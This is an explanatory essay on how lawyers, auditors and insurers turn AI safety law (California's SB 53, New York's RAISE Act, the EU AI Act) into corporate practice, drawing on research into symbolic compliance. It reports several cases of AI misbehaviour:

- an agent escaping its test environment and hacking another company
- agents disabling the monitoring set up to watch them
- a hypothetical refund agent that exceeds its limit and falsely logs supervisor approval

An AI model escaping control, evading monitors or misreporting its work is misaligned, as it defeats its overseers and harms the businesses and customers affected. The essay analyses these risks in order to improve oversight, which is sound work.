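# Lawyers, auditors and insurers as carriers of AI safety practice

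## Who turns AI safety rules into routine practice, and which rules?

AI safety laws bind few companies, mainly developers of very large models. Most other companies encounter AI safety through a lawyer, an auditor or an insurer. For example, an imaginary furniture retailer with 400 employees wants an AI agent for its customer service. The agent, a program built on a large language model, can look up orders, change delivery dates and issue refunds without human approval. The retailer buys it from a software vendor, which rents the underlying model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

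Before a retailer buys an AI agent to deal with customers, its lawyer writes a memo on which laws apply and which promises the vendor should make in the contract. The purchasing department sends the vendor a questionnaire asking where customer data goes, who tested the agent and whether staff can stop it. The vendor returns its answers with a certificate from an auditing firm, which confirms that the vendor manages its AI work according to an international standard. Some months later, the retailer renews its business insurance and finds a new page about AI on the form. None of these steps involves a regulator or requires anyone to watch the agent deal with a customer who demands a refund he is not owed.

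Lawyers, auditors, certifiers, brokers and insurers act here as *professional intermediaries* between those who make a rule and the firms that are supposed to follow it. The retailer is a *deployer*, a firm that uses an AI system somebody else built. The *frontier developer*, at the far end of the chain, builds the most capable general-purpose models.

### What each profession sells

Lawyers sell judgements about legal exposure, and contract wording that shifts some of it to others. Clients pay outside lawyers by the hour and in-house counsel by salary. A lawyer can withhold approval, though a determined chief executive can go ahead without it. Lawyers still have a good deal of discretion, because statutes seldom specify how a company should organise itself to comply. *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025) points out that the act prescribes what a company must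 do but not who inside it must do it. In-house counsel, compliance officers and board secretaries turn the requirements into practice. Law firms send them free bulletins, which also serve as advertising. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) came out two days after amendments to the act took effect and summarised them as eight changes in a five-minute read.

Auditors and certifiers sell a judgment that carries weight because they did not build the system they examine. The company being examined usually chooses and pays the auditor, as it does for its financial accounts. The auditor has leverage because it can refuse a certificate or qualify its opinion, but that hurts the company only if someone else wants to see the certificate or opinion. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, who now campaigns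 for outside audits of developers, thinks large businesses that buy models, insurers deciding whether to write a policy, and investors could want this. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has given money to Brundage's institute. He explained that the insurer values auditing as a way to check compliance with standards it is writing itself, which suggests that insurers can create demand for auditors.

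Insurers lose money when an AI agent causes damage they cover, so they ought to care how it behaves. They can refuse cover, raise the premium or exclude some kinds of loss. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers against hacking rely on long questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry. Many avoid closer inspection because they fear losing clients. Lawyers and auditors have the same problem, since the firms they are supposed to restrain are also their customers.

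### What counts as an alignment concern

Many of the problems that worry the retailer's lawyer, such as leaked data, wrong prices and discrimination, are familiar from older software. An *alignment concern* is a worry that an AI system will pursue aims its developers or users did not intend, deceive them, or escape their control.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left the isolated environment where the company was testing it and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also describes a disclosure OpenAI made in early October. The company had found that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited that disclosure in the suit he filed against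 OpenAI in November. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The retailer could have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose its agent earns a good score for every complaint it closes. The agent starts granting refunds above its limit, because refunds close complaints quickly, and falsely logs them as approved by a supervisor. This could happen without anyone hacking the agent, and even if the vendor's documentation is in order.

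### Rules for the largest developers

The oldest rules that address such behaviour are the developers' own. A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The major developers began writing these documents voluntarily, and California then made them compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The legislature acknowledged in its findings that it was building on existing industry practice, and said it acted because not every developer reported consistently or sufficiently. Sociologists of compliance have studied for decades how company practice becomes law.

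The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

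SB 53 explicitly covers alignment concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a developer's framework must cover models that get around oversight. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. If an agent broke into another company, hurt nobody and did less damage than that, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to materially raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

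The statute also leaves the decisive content to the developer, who sets the capability thresholds and describes the safeguards. Only large developers can be penalized, for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents or breaches of their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company right at the revenue threshold. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the choice of disclosure over liability, arguing that insurers cannot price or reduce risks without data, which compulsory reports would begin to supply. If they are right, the reports are useful even when they don't change anything inside the reporting company.

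New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the Californian model closely. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment rewriting it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It assigns enforcement work to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the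 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Congress has enacted no comparable law. In January 2026 Kahn reported that President Trump had signed an executive order meant to crack down on states that regulate AI, but that his administration had not yet proposed a national standard. Under both state acts, a developer may meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal requirement that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

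### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies much further down the supply chain. It puts duties on "providers", roughly the developers of AI systems and models, and on deployers, including companies outside Europe if people in the EU use the output. It sorts uses by risk, and the high-risk class includes ordinary business software, such as the tools Passador lists for ranking job applicants, monitoring workers, scoring borrowers and setting health-insurance premiums.

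Those high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In June the EU adopted an amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that put them off. It took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the resulting calendar, the main dates of which are these:

| Date | What starts to apply | Who must act |
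|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to promote staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Developers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most disclosure duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and credit | Providers and deployers |
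| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | Providers and other companies in the product's supply chain |

This means little for the furniture retailer at present, because a customer-service agent is not ordinarily a high-risk system. If the retailer also buys software to rank job applicants for a European branch, duties for that software begin in December 2027. The staff-knowledge duty already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they need only support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level, which makes it easier to offer a record of training sessions as evidence of compliance.

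Lawyers' advice can extend the effect of a disclosure rule to companies it does not bind. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, relays advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis on the requirement that AI-generated content carry machine-readable marks. That requirement falls on providers, and those with older systems had until 2 December 2026 to meet it. Morgan Lewis nonetheless advised deployers to ask their suppliers how they mark content and whether they were relying on the extra time.

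On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a separate instrument for the most advanced models, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory, and a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

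In its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires much more information about a model's behaviour than the American statutes do. A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. Every full assessment must cover four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists misalignment with human intent, collusion between AI systems, and a model's ability to detect when someone is evaluating it among the possible causes. Signatories must also run tests good enough to indicate how a model will behave outside the test, so filing a policy on testing is not enough.

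Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to back this up. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It is less certain how much the Commission will learn on its own. 高 reports that after the Hugging Face break-in Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

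### How the rules reach everyone else

The safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the systems that other companies build on them. The American statutes are just as narrow, and California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The furniture retailer and its vendor have no duties under SB 53 or RAISE because neither has trained a large enough model. (Both statutes use the word "deploy", but to mean a developer releasing its model to others.) The retailer also cannot sue under RAISE, which rules out private claims. Only a handful of developers are subject to these laws, though many thousands of businesses use their models.

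The retailer does get information. Developers must now publish their frameworks, the intended uses of each model and any general restrictions on its use, and large developers face penalties if they misstate how they manage catastrophic risk. A lawyer can turn such a statement into a warranty in the vendor's contract, an auditor can check it, and an insurer can ask about it on a form, but none of them is required to do so.

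They can do the same with voluntary guidance. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It groups its recommendations under four verbs, govern, map, measure and manage, and any organisation may follow as much of it as it likes. Once a contract obliges the vendor to run a programme "consistent with" the NIST framework, the vendor has a contractual duty that no law imposed. That wording doesn't settle how demanding the duty is, because two companies can both follow the framework and test their agents very differently.

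General law also applies to deployers, and its remedies can be more severe than those in the AI statutes. Bonta's suit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety. Boone reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. That remedy could far exceed SB 53's million-dollar cap. The retailer is exposed to similar claims under consumer protection, negligence and contract law, and its lawyer will probably devote more of the memo to those than to catastrophic risk.

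### Amplifying and flattening

Lawyers, auditors and insurers can *amplify* a safety demand by applying it to firms the law does not cover, or by asking for stronger evidence than the law does. They can also *flatten* it by replacing a question about how a system behaves with one about whether a document or procedure exists. The practical test for flattening is whether a firm could give a fully satisfactory answer while its AI system was misbehaving.

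"Do you have a policy on testing AI agents?" is a flattened question because the vendor can truthfully say yes even while its agent grants itself refund approvals. The retailer's lawyer could instead ask for the results of trials in which the agent could gain by exceeding its limit, including how often it did so and whether its log was accurate. The vendor cannot answer that well without having looked at the agent's behaviour. The answer would still be a document, but it would record what the agent did in the trials.

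An insurer that uses a form to ask 10,000 customers the policy question spreads AI safety practice to many firms that no frontier statute covers, but also oversimplifies it. The form may still do some good if a few hundred of those firms discover that nobody is in charge of their agents and appoint someone, though it would not reveal the false entries in the retailer's refund log.

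## Why does law change meaning inside organisations?

American employment law is where sociologists have most closely studied how paperwork displaces a law's purpose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work by race, sex and some other characteristics, but Congress did not define discrimination or specify how employers should avoid it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, spent decades studying how employers responded to that gap and published her full account in *Working Law* (2016). She used the term *legal endogeneity* for the process in which regulated organisations shape what a law means, until courts and regulators accept the organisations' own practices as compliance.

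### From an undefined word to a court's verdict

Employers who wanted to obey Title VII could not learn from its text how to hire or promote, so they asked professionals. Seron (2018), in a review of *Working Law*, lists among these professionals human resources managers, lawyers, management consultants and the insurers who sell cover against employees' lawsuits. Their professional literature described the law as hostile, volatile and uncertain. Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, another review of the book, writes that experts exaggerated the legal risk to get firms to buy compliance measures. Under the professionals' guidance, employers came to see the problem as how to avoid losing a lawsuit rather than how to stop discriminating.

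To avoid losing a lawsuit, a company needs something to show the court. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures, appointed diversity officers and ran training. Edelman calls these symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law, whatever else they do. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) summarises Edelman's argument before applying it to privacy. She grants that a written policy can be a first step towards changing how a company behaves, but a company can also hear every complaint and reject them all.

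Managers and company lawyers then began applying the law inside these structures, and brought managers' priorities to it. Edelman calls this managerialisation. An employee who believes she lost a promotion because she is a woman takes her complaint to the human resources department, which may treat it as a clash of personalities and look for a settlement that gets the office working again. Many employees go no further. Those who do consult a lawyer may hear that it is hard to win a case against a company with a well-run complaints process. Seron describes an experiment in which people read a company's diversity statement alongside figures showing that the company failed to promote women and minorities, and still rated it as fair.

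Judges completed the process by accepting employers' own procedures as part of a legal defence. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that having a grievance procedure did not by itself protect an employer from a harassment claim, but hinted that a better procedure might have helped. After two decisions in 1998, an employer could win some harassment cases by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. This defence should depend on how good the procedures are, but lower courts did not always assess their quality. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not guarantee her protection from retaliation. The court recognised that the policy was deficient but still ruled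 for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) use that case as an illustration and measure how common such reasoning was. They sampled 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, and trained law students to record how each opinion treated 45 kinds of policy, office and practice. They counted a judge as deferring if she took one of these as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In the district courts, 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s contained at least one such deferral, and over 35% did by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

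Employees usually lost when judges deferred. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything at all were about two-thirds lower, after allowing for the judge's politics and the type of case. When the judge had instead examined a structure and found it adequate, the employee's odds were barely any worse than under deference. Krieger and colleagues could not tell from written opinions whether deference produced these rulings or merely justified decisions the judges had reached on other grounds. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, however, so it is hard to dismiss deference as a pretext used by conservative ones. Because the study is about how judges reason, it cannot show how many of the winning employers had in fact discriminated.

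### Do AI safety laws invite the same treatment?

*Let’s Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. AI safety law meets all three, though more fully in some places than in others.

California's SB 53 specifies exactly which developers it covers but lets them set their own thresholds and safeguards. The Supreme Court made employers' procedures a formal defence only 34 years after the Civil Rights Act. California took a comparable step in the statute itself by letting the state enforce a large developer's own framework against it, which makes the framework part of the legal standard from the first day. The attorney general can then enforce any specific promises in the framework, but the developer's lawyers also have a reason to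 write promises that are hard to break.

In Europe, private bodies fill in much of the law's detail. Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, traces this practice to 1985, when the EU decided to limit its product directives to basic requirements and let European standards organisations add the technical rules. She also notes that AI developers already had their own codes of conduct and ethical frameworks when the AI Act arrived. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice leaves less open to interpretation than SB 53, but somebody still has to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough.

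The lack of an outcome measure is a worse problem for AI safety than it was for civil rights. An employer's promotions can be counted, even if judges often ignored the figures. Catastrophic risk, as the American statutes define it, concerns an event that may never happen, and a year without a catastrophe is what one would expect from good safeguards and, most of the time, from poor ones too. Krieger and colleagues report that *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011), an earlier article on the same data, found judges most inclined to defer where they had to infer an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe whether a model is trying to deceive its developer either. A regulator without a good test for such deception may rely on what is visible, such as the existence of a committee that reviews test results.

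Deployers are in a better position. The furniture retailer can compare the refunds its agent logged as approved with the approvals its supervisors gave, and count the mismatches.

Intermediaries matter less to the handful of frontier developers, which employ their own safety researchers and deal with regulators directly, than to everyone else. They are also the most likely to defer to certificates. Judges will seldom get to interpret RAISE or SB 53, because RAISE allows no private lawsuits and only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Purchasing departments and underwriters will decide far more often whether a certificate is good enough, and they don't publish their reasons as courts do. Shauhin Talesh, a law professor, has extended Edelman's theory to insurers for similar reasons.

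More precise drafting would not necessarily help. Waldman argues that clear rules also fail when they require a process. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep records of how they process personal data, and lets them use impact assessments to protect themselves from liability even for high-risk processing. A company can produce both kinds of document without changing what it does with the data. SB 53 clearly requires a yearly review of a safety framework, but a company could complete that review in a few hours.

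### Why companies copy procedures and then ignore them

Edelman built on the work of the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who tried in 1977 to explain why organisations maintain so many formal procedures that have little to do with their daily work. They argued that an organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency. Banks, customers and officials expect a proper company to have certain offices and policies, and one that lacks them looks negligent even if it is well run. But following every procedure strictly would interfere with the work, so organisations *decouple* procedure from practice. They keep the procedures on display, let staff work by other rules, and avoid inspecting the difference too closely.

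Decoupling does not require a conspiracy. A compliance manager at the retailer's software vendor might sincerely maintain a rule that a second person reviews every change to the agent's instructions, while the engineers, with a release due every Thursday, approve one another's changes without reading them.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same business come to look so alike. They called the setting an *organisational field*, which includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as the competing firms (definition quoted in Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013, *Privacy in Europe*). A law or a powerful customer can force everyone in a field to adopt the same procedure. Firms that are unsure what to do imitate those that seem successful, and professionals who trained together carry the same methods from job to job. Employment policies spread in much this way.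 According to Seron, government devised the structures, its contractors and the universities adopted them, and other private employers followed to look legitimate among their peers.

Good practice can also spread by imitation, but an imitator can usually see only another firm's policy, not its results. A vendor can copy a competitor's AI policy in a day and learn nothing about how often the competitor's agent breaks it. Dobbin gives an example. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, corporations proposed new ethics codes, and regulators endorsed the idea. The corporations then handed the drafting to consultants, who produced uniform guidelines that had no force.

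### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that outside inspections often fail to expose decoupling. Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not easily judge medicine or teaching, so they examined each organisation's own system for controlling quality. An auditor could confirm that a hospital had a procedure for reviewing errors, and that staff filled in the forms, without finding out whether patients fared any better.

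Power saw two ways for auditing to go wrong. An organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors and shield everybody else from them, which is another form of decoupling. Or the audit may distort the work itself, as staff spend their time on whatever leaves a record. Similarly, an auditor who cannot tell whether the retailer's agent will deceive a supervisor can fall back on what is documented, and confirm instead that the vendor has a testing policy.

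In 2017 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal offered a way to think about why rule-makers put up with this. Older accounts of regulation had two parties, the regulator and its target. Their account added a third, the intermediary, which regulators use because they lack its technical knowledge, staff, access to the firm and, sometimes, the firm's trust. Each of these makes the regulator dependent on the intermediary. An agency that relies on auditors for expertise, for example, cannot easily tell when their work is poor. The target may win the intermediary over, most simply by paying it, and the intermediary may push for rules that require its own services. One organisation can also hold more than one role. The AI Underwriting Company, which writes both standards and insurance, is part rule-maker and part intermediary.

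Gatekeeper theory, which legal scholars developed mainly for financial markets, gives a reason to trust an auditor even when the company being audited pays it. A gatekeeper is a professional whose approval a company needs before it can do something, such as sell shares to the public. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, treats the gatekeeper's reputation as a kind of bond. An audit firm with thousands of clients earns only a little from each, and it could lose the others if it endorses one client's false accounts. It should therefore refuse to endorse them, even if it loses that client.

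The argument assumes that bad approvals come to light, that customers then punish the firm, and that the person who signs feels the firm's loss as his own. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is the standard example of this failing. Enron was one of the firm's many clients, but it mattered enormously to the Houston partners who handled it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen did lose its reputation and collapsed in 2002, but by then Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

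Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, has since applied the theory to AI. One difficulty there follows directly from flattening. Suppose a certifier states only that the vendor has a process for testing agents. If the retailer's agent then falsifies its refund log, the certifier's statement is still true, so its reputation need not suffer. A certifier that asserts less about an agent's behaviour puts less of its reputation at risk, so that reputation gives the retailer less assurance.

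### Privacy officers who did more than the law required

American privacy law suggests that vague law doesn't always turn into mere paperwork, though Edelman's account might imply that it does. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven companies, found that few gave privacy any attention, and blamed the ambiguity of the law. When Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley returned to the subject fifteen years later, the statutes were still patchy, but large companies now employed chief privacy officers. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed officers whom others in the profession had named as leaders. These officers treated legal rules as a minimum and saw their job as keeping customers' trust and respecting what customers expected, which went well beyond collecting consent forms.

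The comparison with Europe gives stronger reason to doubt that more precise rules would solve the problem. *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024; first published in 2015) found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, leaned towards compliance processes.

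Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American result to developments around the statutes. The Federal Trade Commission had begun to bring privacy cases under its general power to police unfair and deceptive practices. States made companies disclose data breaches, and journalists and campaigners kept pressing companies on privacy. The 2013 article adds European limits on international data transfers and the rapid growth of a privacy profession. In those conditions a company could not be sure what would next get it into trouble, so a checklist offered limited protection and it was worth paying for a well-informed privacy officer with access to the board.

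Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, credits this research but focuses on the people who build the products. He interviewed engineers, and lawyers who draft privacy notices. Many of them took privacy to mean giving users notice, or encryption. Few of the engineers could remember meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss their work. He cites Snapchat as one example of the results, because it led users to believe that their pictures would vanish when recipients had several ways to keep them. His later work is harsher, and by 2020 he was arguing that training sessions, audits and paper trails were replacing real protection. A later book draws on 125 interviews over four years. According to a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, it shows companies constraining their privacy staff and using their work to serve data extraction.

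The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. By Waldman's count, Bamberger and Mulligan's American findings rest on nine leading privacy professionals describing their own work. *The Modern Privacy Function* reports that the wider project included almost one hundred interviews in five countries, but it too concentrated on leading officers, along with regulators and other specialists. Waldman talked to people several levels further down, mostly in technology companies, and his sample was not random either. Meyer and Rowan would expect the same organisation to have a conscientious officer at the top and an engineer who has never met her. Neither project measured whether anyone's data was safer.

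Waldman does agree with Bamberger and Mulligan that enforcement matters. Waldman found that companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention were better at getting privacy into design, and Bamberger and Mulligan give the Federal Trade Commission much of the credit for privacy officers' influence. Vague law seems to do least harm where a regulator actively enforces it and failures become public. SB 53's incident reports are a possible counterpart to breach notices, but they go to a state office rather than to affected customers, so they will probably generate less of the publicity that made companies take privacy seriously.

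### Which diversity programmes changed who got promoted

Interviews and court opinions do not show whether any of these structures work. In *Best practices or best guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested this by combining federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of each employer's practices. They sorted diversity programmes into three approaches. Some made a person or group responsible for results, for instance through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or a dedicated member of staff. Others tried to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback. The rest tried to make women and minority workers less isolated through networking and mentoring. To judge these approaches, they measured the share of management jobs held by white women, black women and black men.

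Programmes that assigned responsibility produced the broadest gains. Networking and mentoring had modest effects, and training and diversity evaluations had the least. These other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had made somebody responsible. In their summary of the study, Krieger and colleagues stress goals that someone will hold the organisation to, such as the hiring and promotion targets in agreements with federal contractors. They add that some of the most popular measures may have harmed minority groups.

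This is evidence that not all compliance structures are just for show. A committee is as easy to fake as a training course, yet on average committees were associated with a change in who became a manager, and courses mostly were not. The committees may not have caused the change, because companies that appoint one may already have intended to change. Following the same workplaces for three decades reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Scholars responding to Edelman's book also allow that some compliance structures may work. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) notes that managerialisation is not always detrimental, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as an open question.

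Nobody has repeated the study for AI. If its result carries over, the retailer would gain more from making one manager responsible for the number of wrongful refunds than from the staff training that companies cite as evidence of AI literacy under the EU AI Act.

### Signs that a procedure works

Some judges did examine what employers presented to them. Krieger and colleagues cite *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) as an example of proper scrutiny. The company had denied a promotion to a woman married to another employee, citing its rule against nepotism. The court looked at how the company had used the rule and decided in her favour. The company had not applied the rule in many cases where a male applicant's wife worked there, nobody had mentioned it to the woman until she complained, and promoting her would not have broken it.

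An auditor, an underwriter or the retailer's own lawyer could examine the controls on an AI agent in the same spirit:

| Control | What a company can show even if the control is symbolic | What a working control leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The written limit | Refunds matched against supervisors' own records, with a count of mismatches |
| Officer responsible for AI | A name and a job description | A launch the officer delayed, and an error rate she answers for |
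| Testing before release | A statement that tests took place | How often the agent failed, and what the vendor changed afterwards |
| Channel for reporting problems | An address on the staff website | Reports that bypassed the manager concerned, and what came of them |
| Staff training | Attendance records | Engineers who can describe the last time a rule stopped them |

Companies could learn to fake these signs too. If insurers asked for the number of delayed launches, some companies would start logging trivial delays. Evidence is harder to fake when it comes from outside the compliance department, from bank records, customers' complaints or a conversation with an engineer. The absence of these signs can also mislead, since an officer who has never delayed a launch may work for a company that has had no reason to delay one.

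## What do lawyers tell companies to do about AI risk?

Someone has to ask for evidence that a control works, and the retailer's lawyer is often the first person who can. What she asks for depends partly on what other lawyers have told her. Law firms send out free bulletins, called client alerts, about new AI statutes, and these usually end with a list of recommended steps. A lawyer who has never worked on AI can turn a couple of alerts into a task list in an afternoon.

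### What client alerts recommend

Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025) explained SB 53 to clients of the law firm Skadden in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, published soon after Governor Newsom signed the law. They mention the duty to report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. They recommend that companies find out whether the law covers them, draft a safety framework, set up procedures for reporting incidents, revise their employment policies to protect whistleblowers, and watch for similar laws in other states. None of these five steps deals with how a developer would notice that a model had deceived it, which it must do before it can report the deception.

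*California's SB 53* (2026), a National Law Review alert from the following July, mentions deception and loss of control only in a sentence about the anonymised incident summaries that California will start publishing by January 2027. The action items are again scoping, a framework, an escalation procedure and a whistleblower policy. The alert urges developers to treat the framework as a "living governance document" and not as a filing. But it suggests aligning the framework with NIST's guidance on generative AI or with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and neither document sets a test that a model has to pass.

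Alerts on New York's law are much the same. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) opens by telling developers they will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report incidents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises them to have compliance programmes ready even though the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. On EU law, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) tells organisations to confirm which systems are in scope, which deadlines apply and which teams are responsible for the next steps. Its list of work to plan well in advance does include testing, along with classification, supplier engagement, documentation and budget.

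Lawyers tend to recommend the work they know how to do. They can decide whether a statute covers a client, draft a policy or rewrite an employment contract, but few could design a test that tries to get a model to lie. In *California's SB 53*, an alert for a Los Angeles firm, Glassman writes that AI risk is "no longer only a technological matter" but also one of law and corporate governance. That is true, and a developer with a large safety team may need to hear it, but a company without such a team could take it as permission to give the whole problem to its legal department.

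Law firms' free publications are advertising, and it would be unfair to judge the profession by them, since the memos written for paying clients may be far more specific. But those memos are confidential, and most companies that use AI will never commission one about frontier models, so many in-house lawyers have only the free publications to rely on.

The statutes also don't cover most readers of these alerts, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* tells deployers so. Fisher Phillips represents employers, but its *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* still lists steps for "businesses" to take in 2026. The National Law Review's alert tells companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to check whether SB 53 applies to them. The furniture retailer's agent runs on a frontier model, so the retailer could easily think that it deploys one and pay for legal advice when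 it has no duties.

*Summary of SB 53*, by Onit, which sells software to legal departments, advises companies that buy AI but don't develop it. It expects vendors to supply more safety frameworks and system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model and how it behaved, and it recommends that purchasing teams request and evaluate these documents. Requesting them is easy, but evaluating them requires someone who can read a long technical report and work out what it implies for a particular product, such as a refund agent to which the vendor has added its own instructions and given access to the payment system. A purchasing team without such a person will probably record that it received the system card without evaluating it.

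White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) covered 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals. Sixty-three percent said their organisation had a policy on employees' use of AI, ranging from 79% among organisations with the highest revenue to 34% among those with the lowest. Sixty percent said their organisation considered AI and other new technologies in its company-wide risk management. Four-fifths of those, or just under half of the whole sample, claimed to have controls that monitor whether AI is trustworthy and reliable.

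The survey covered whether companies had such controls, but not what problems the controls had caught. Its findings on private messaging apps suggest caution about how well the controls work. Many of the same companies had written policies on employees' use of these apps for work, but only a minority collected or audited the messages, and White & Case's own lawyers questioned how well companies were enforcing the policies.

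### Guidance for lawyers who use AI, and for lawyers who advise on it

The legal profession has written a great deal about AI, mostly about lawyers' own use of it. The best-known example is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently and check its output as carefully as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. If they bill by the hour, they may charge only for the hours they worked, even if the job would have taken longer without the tool. The state bars of California and Florida had already published guidance on similar questions.

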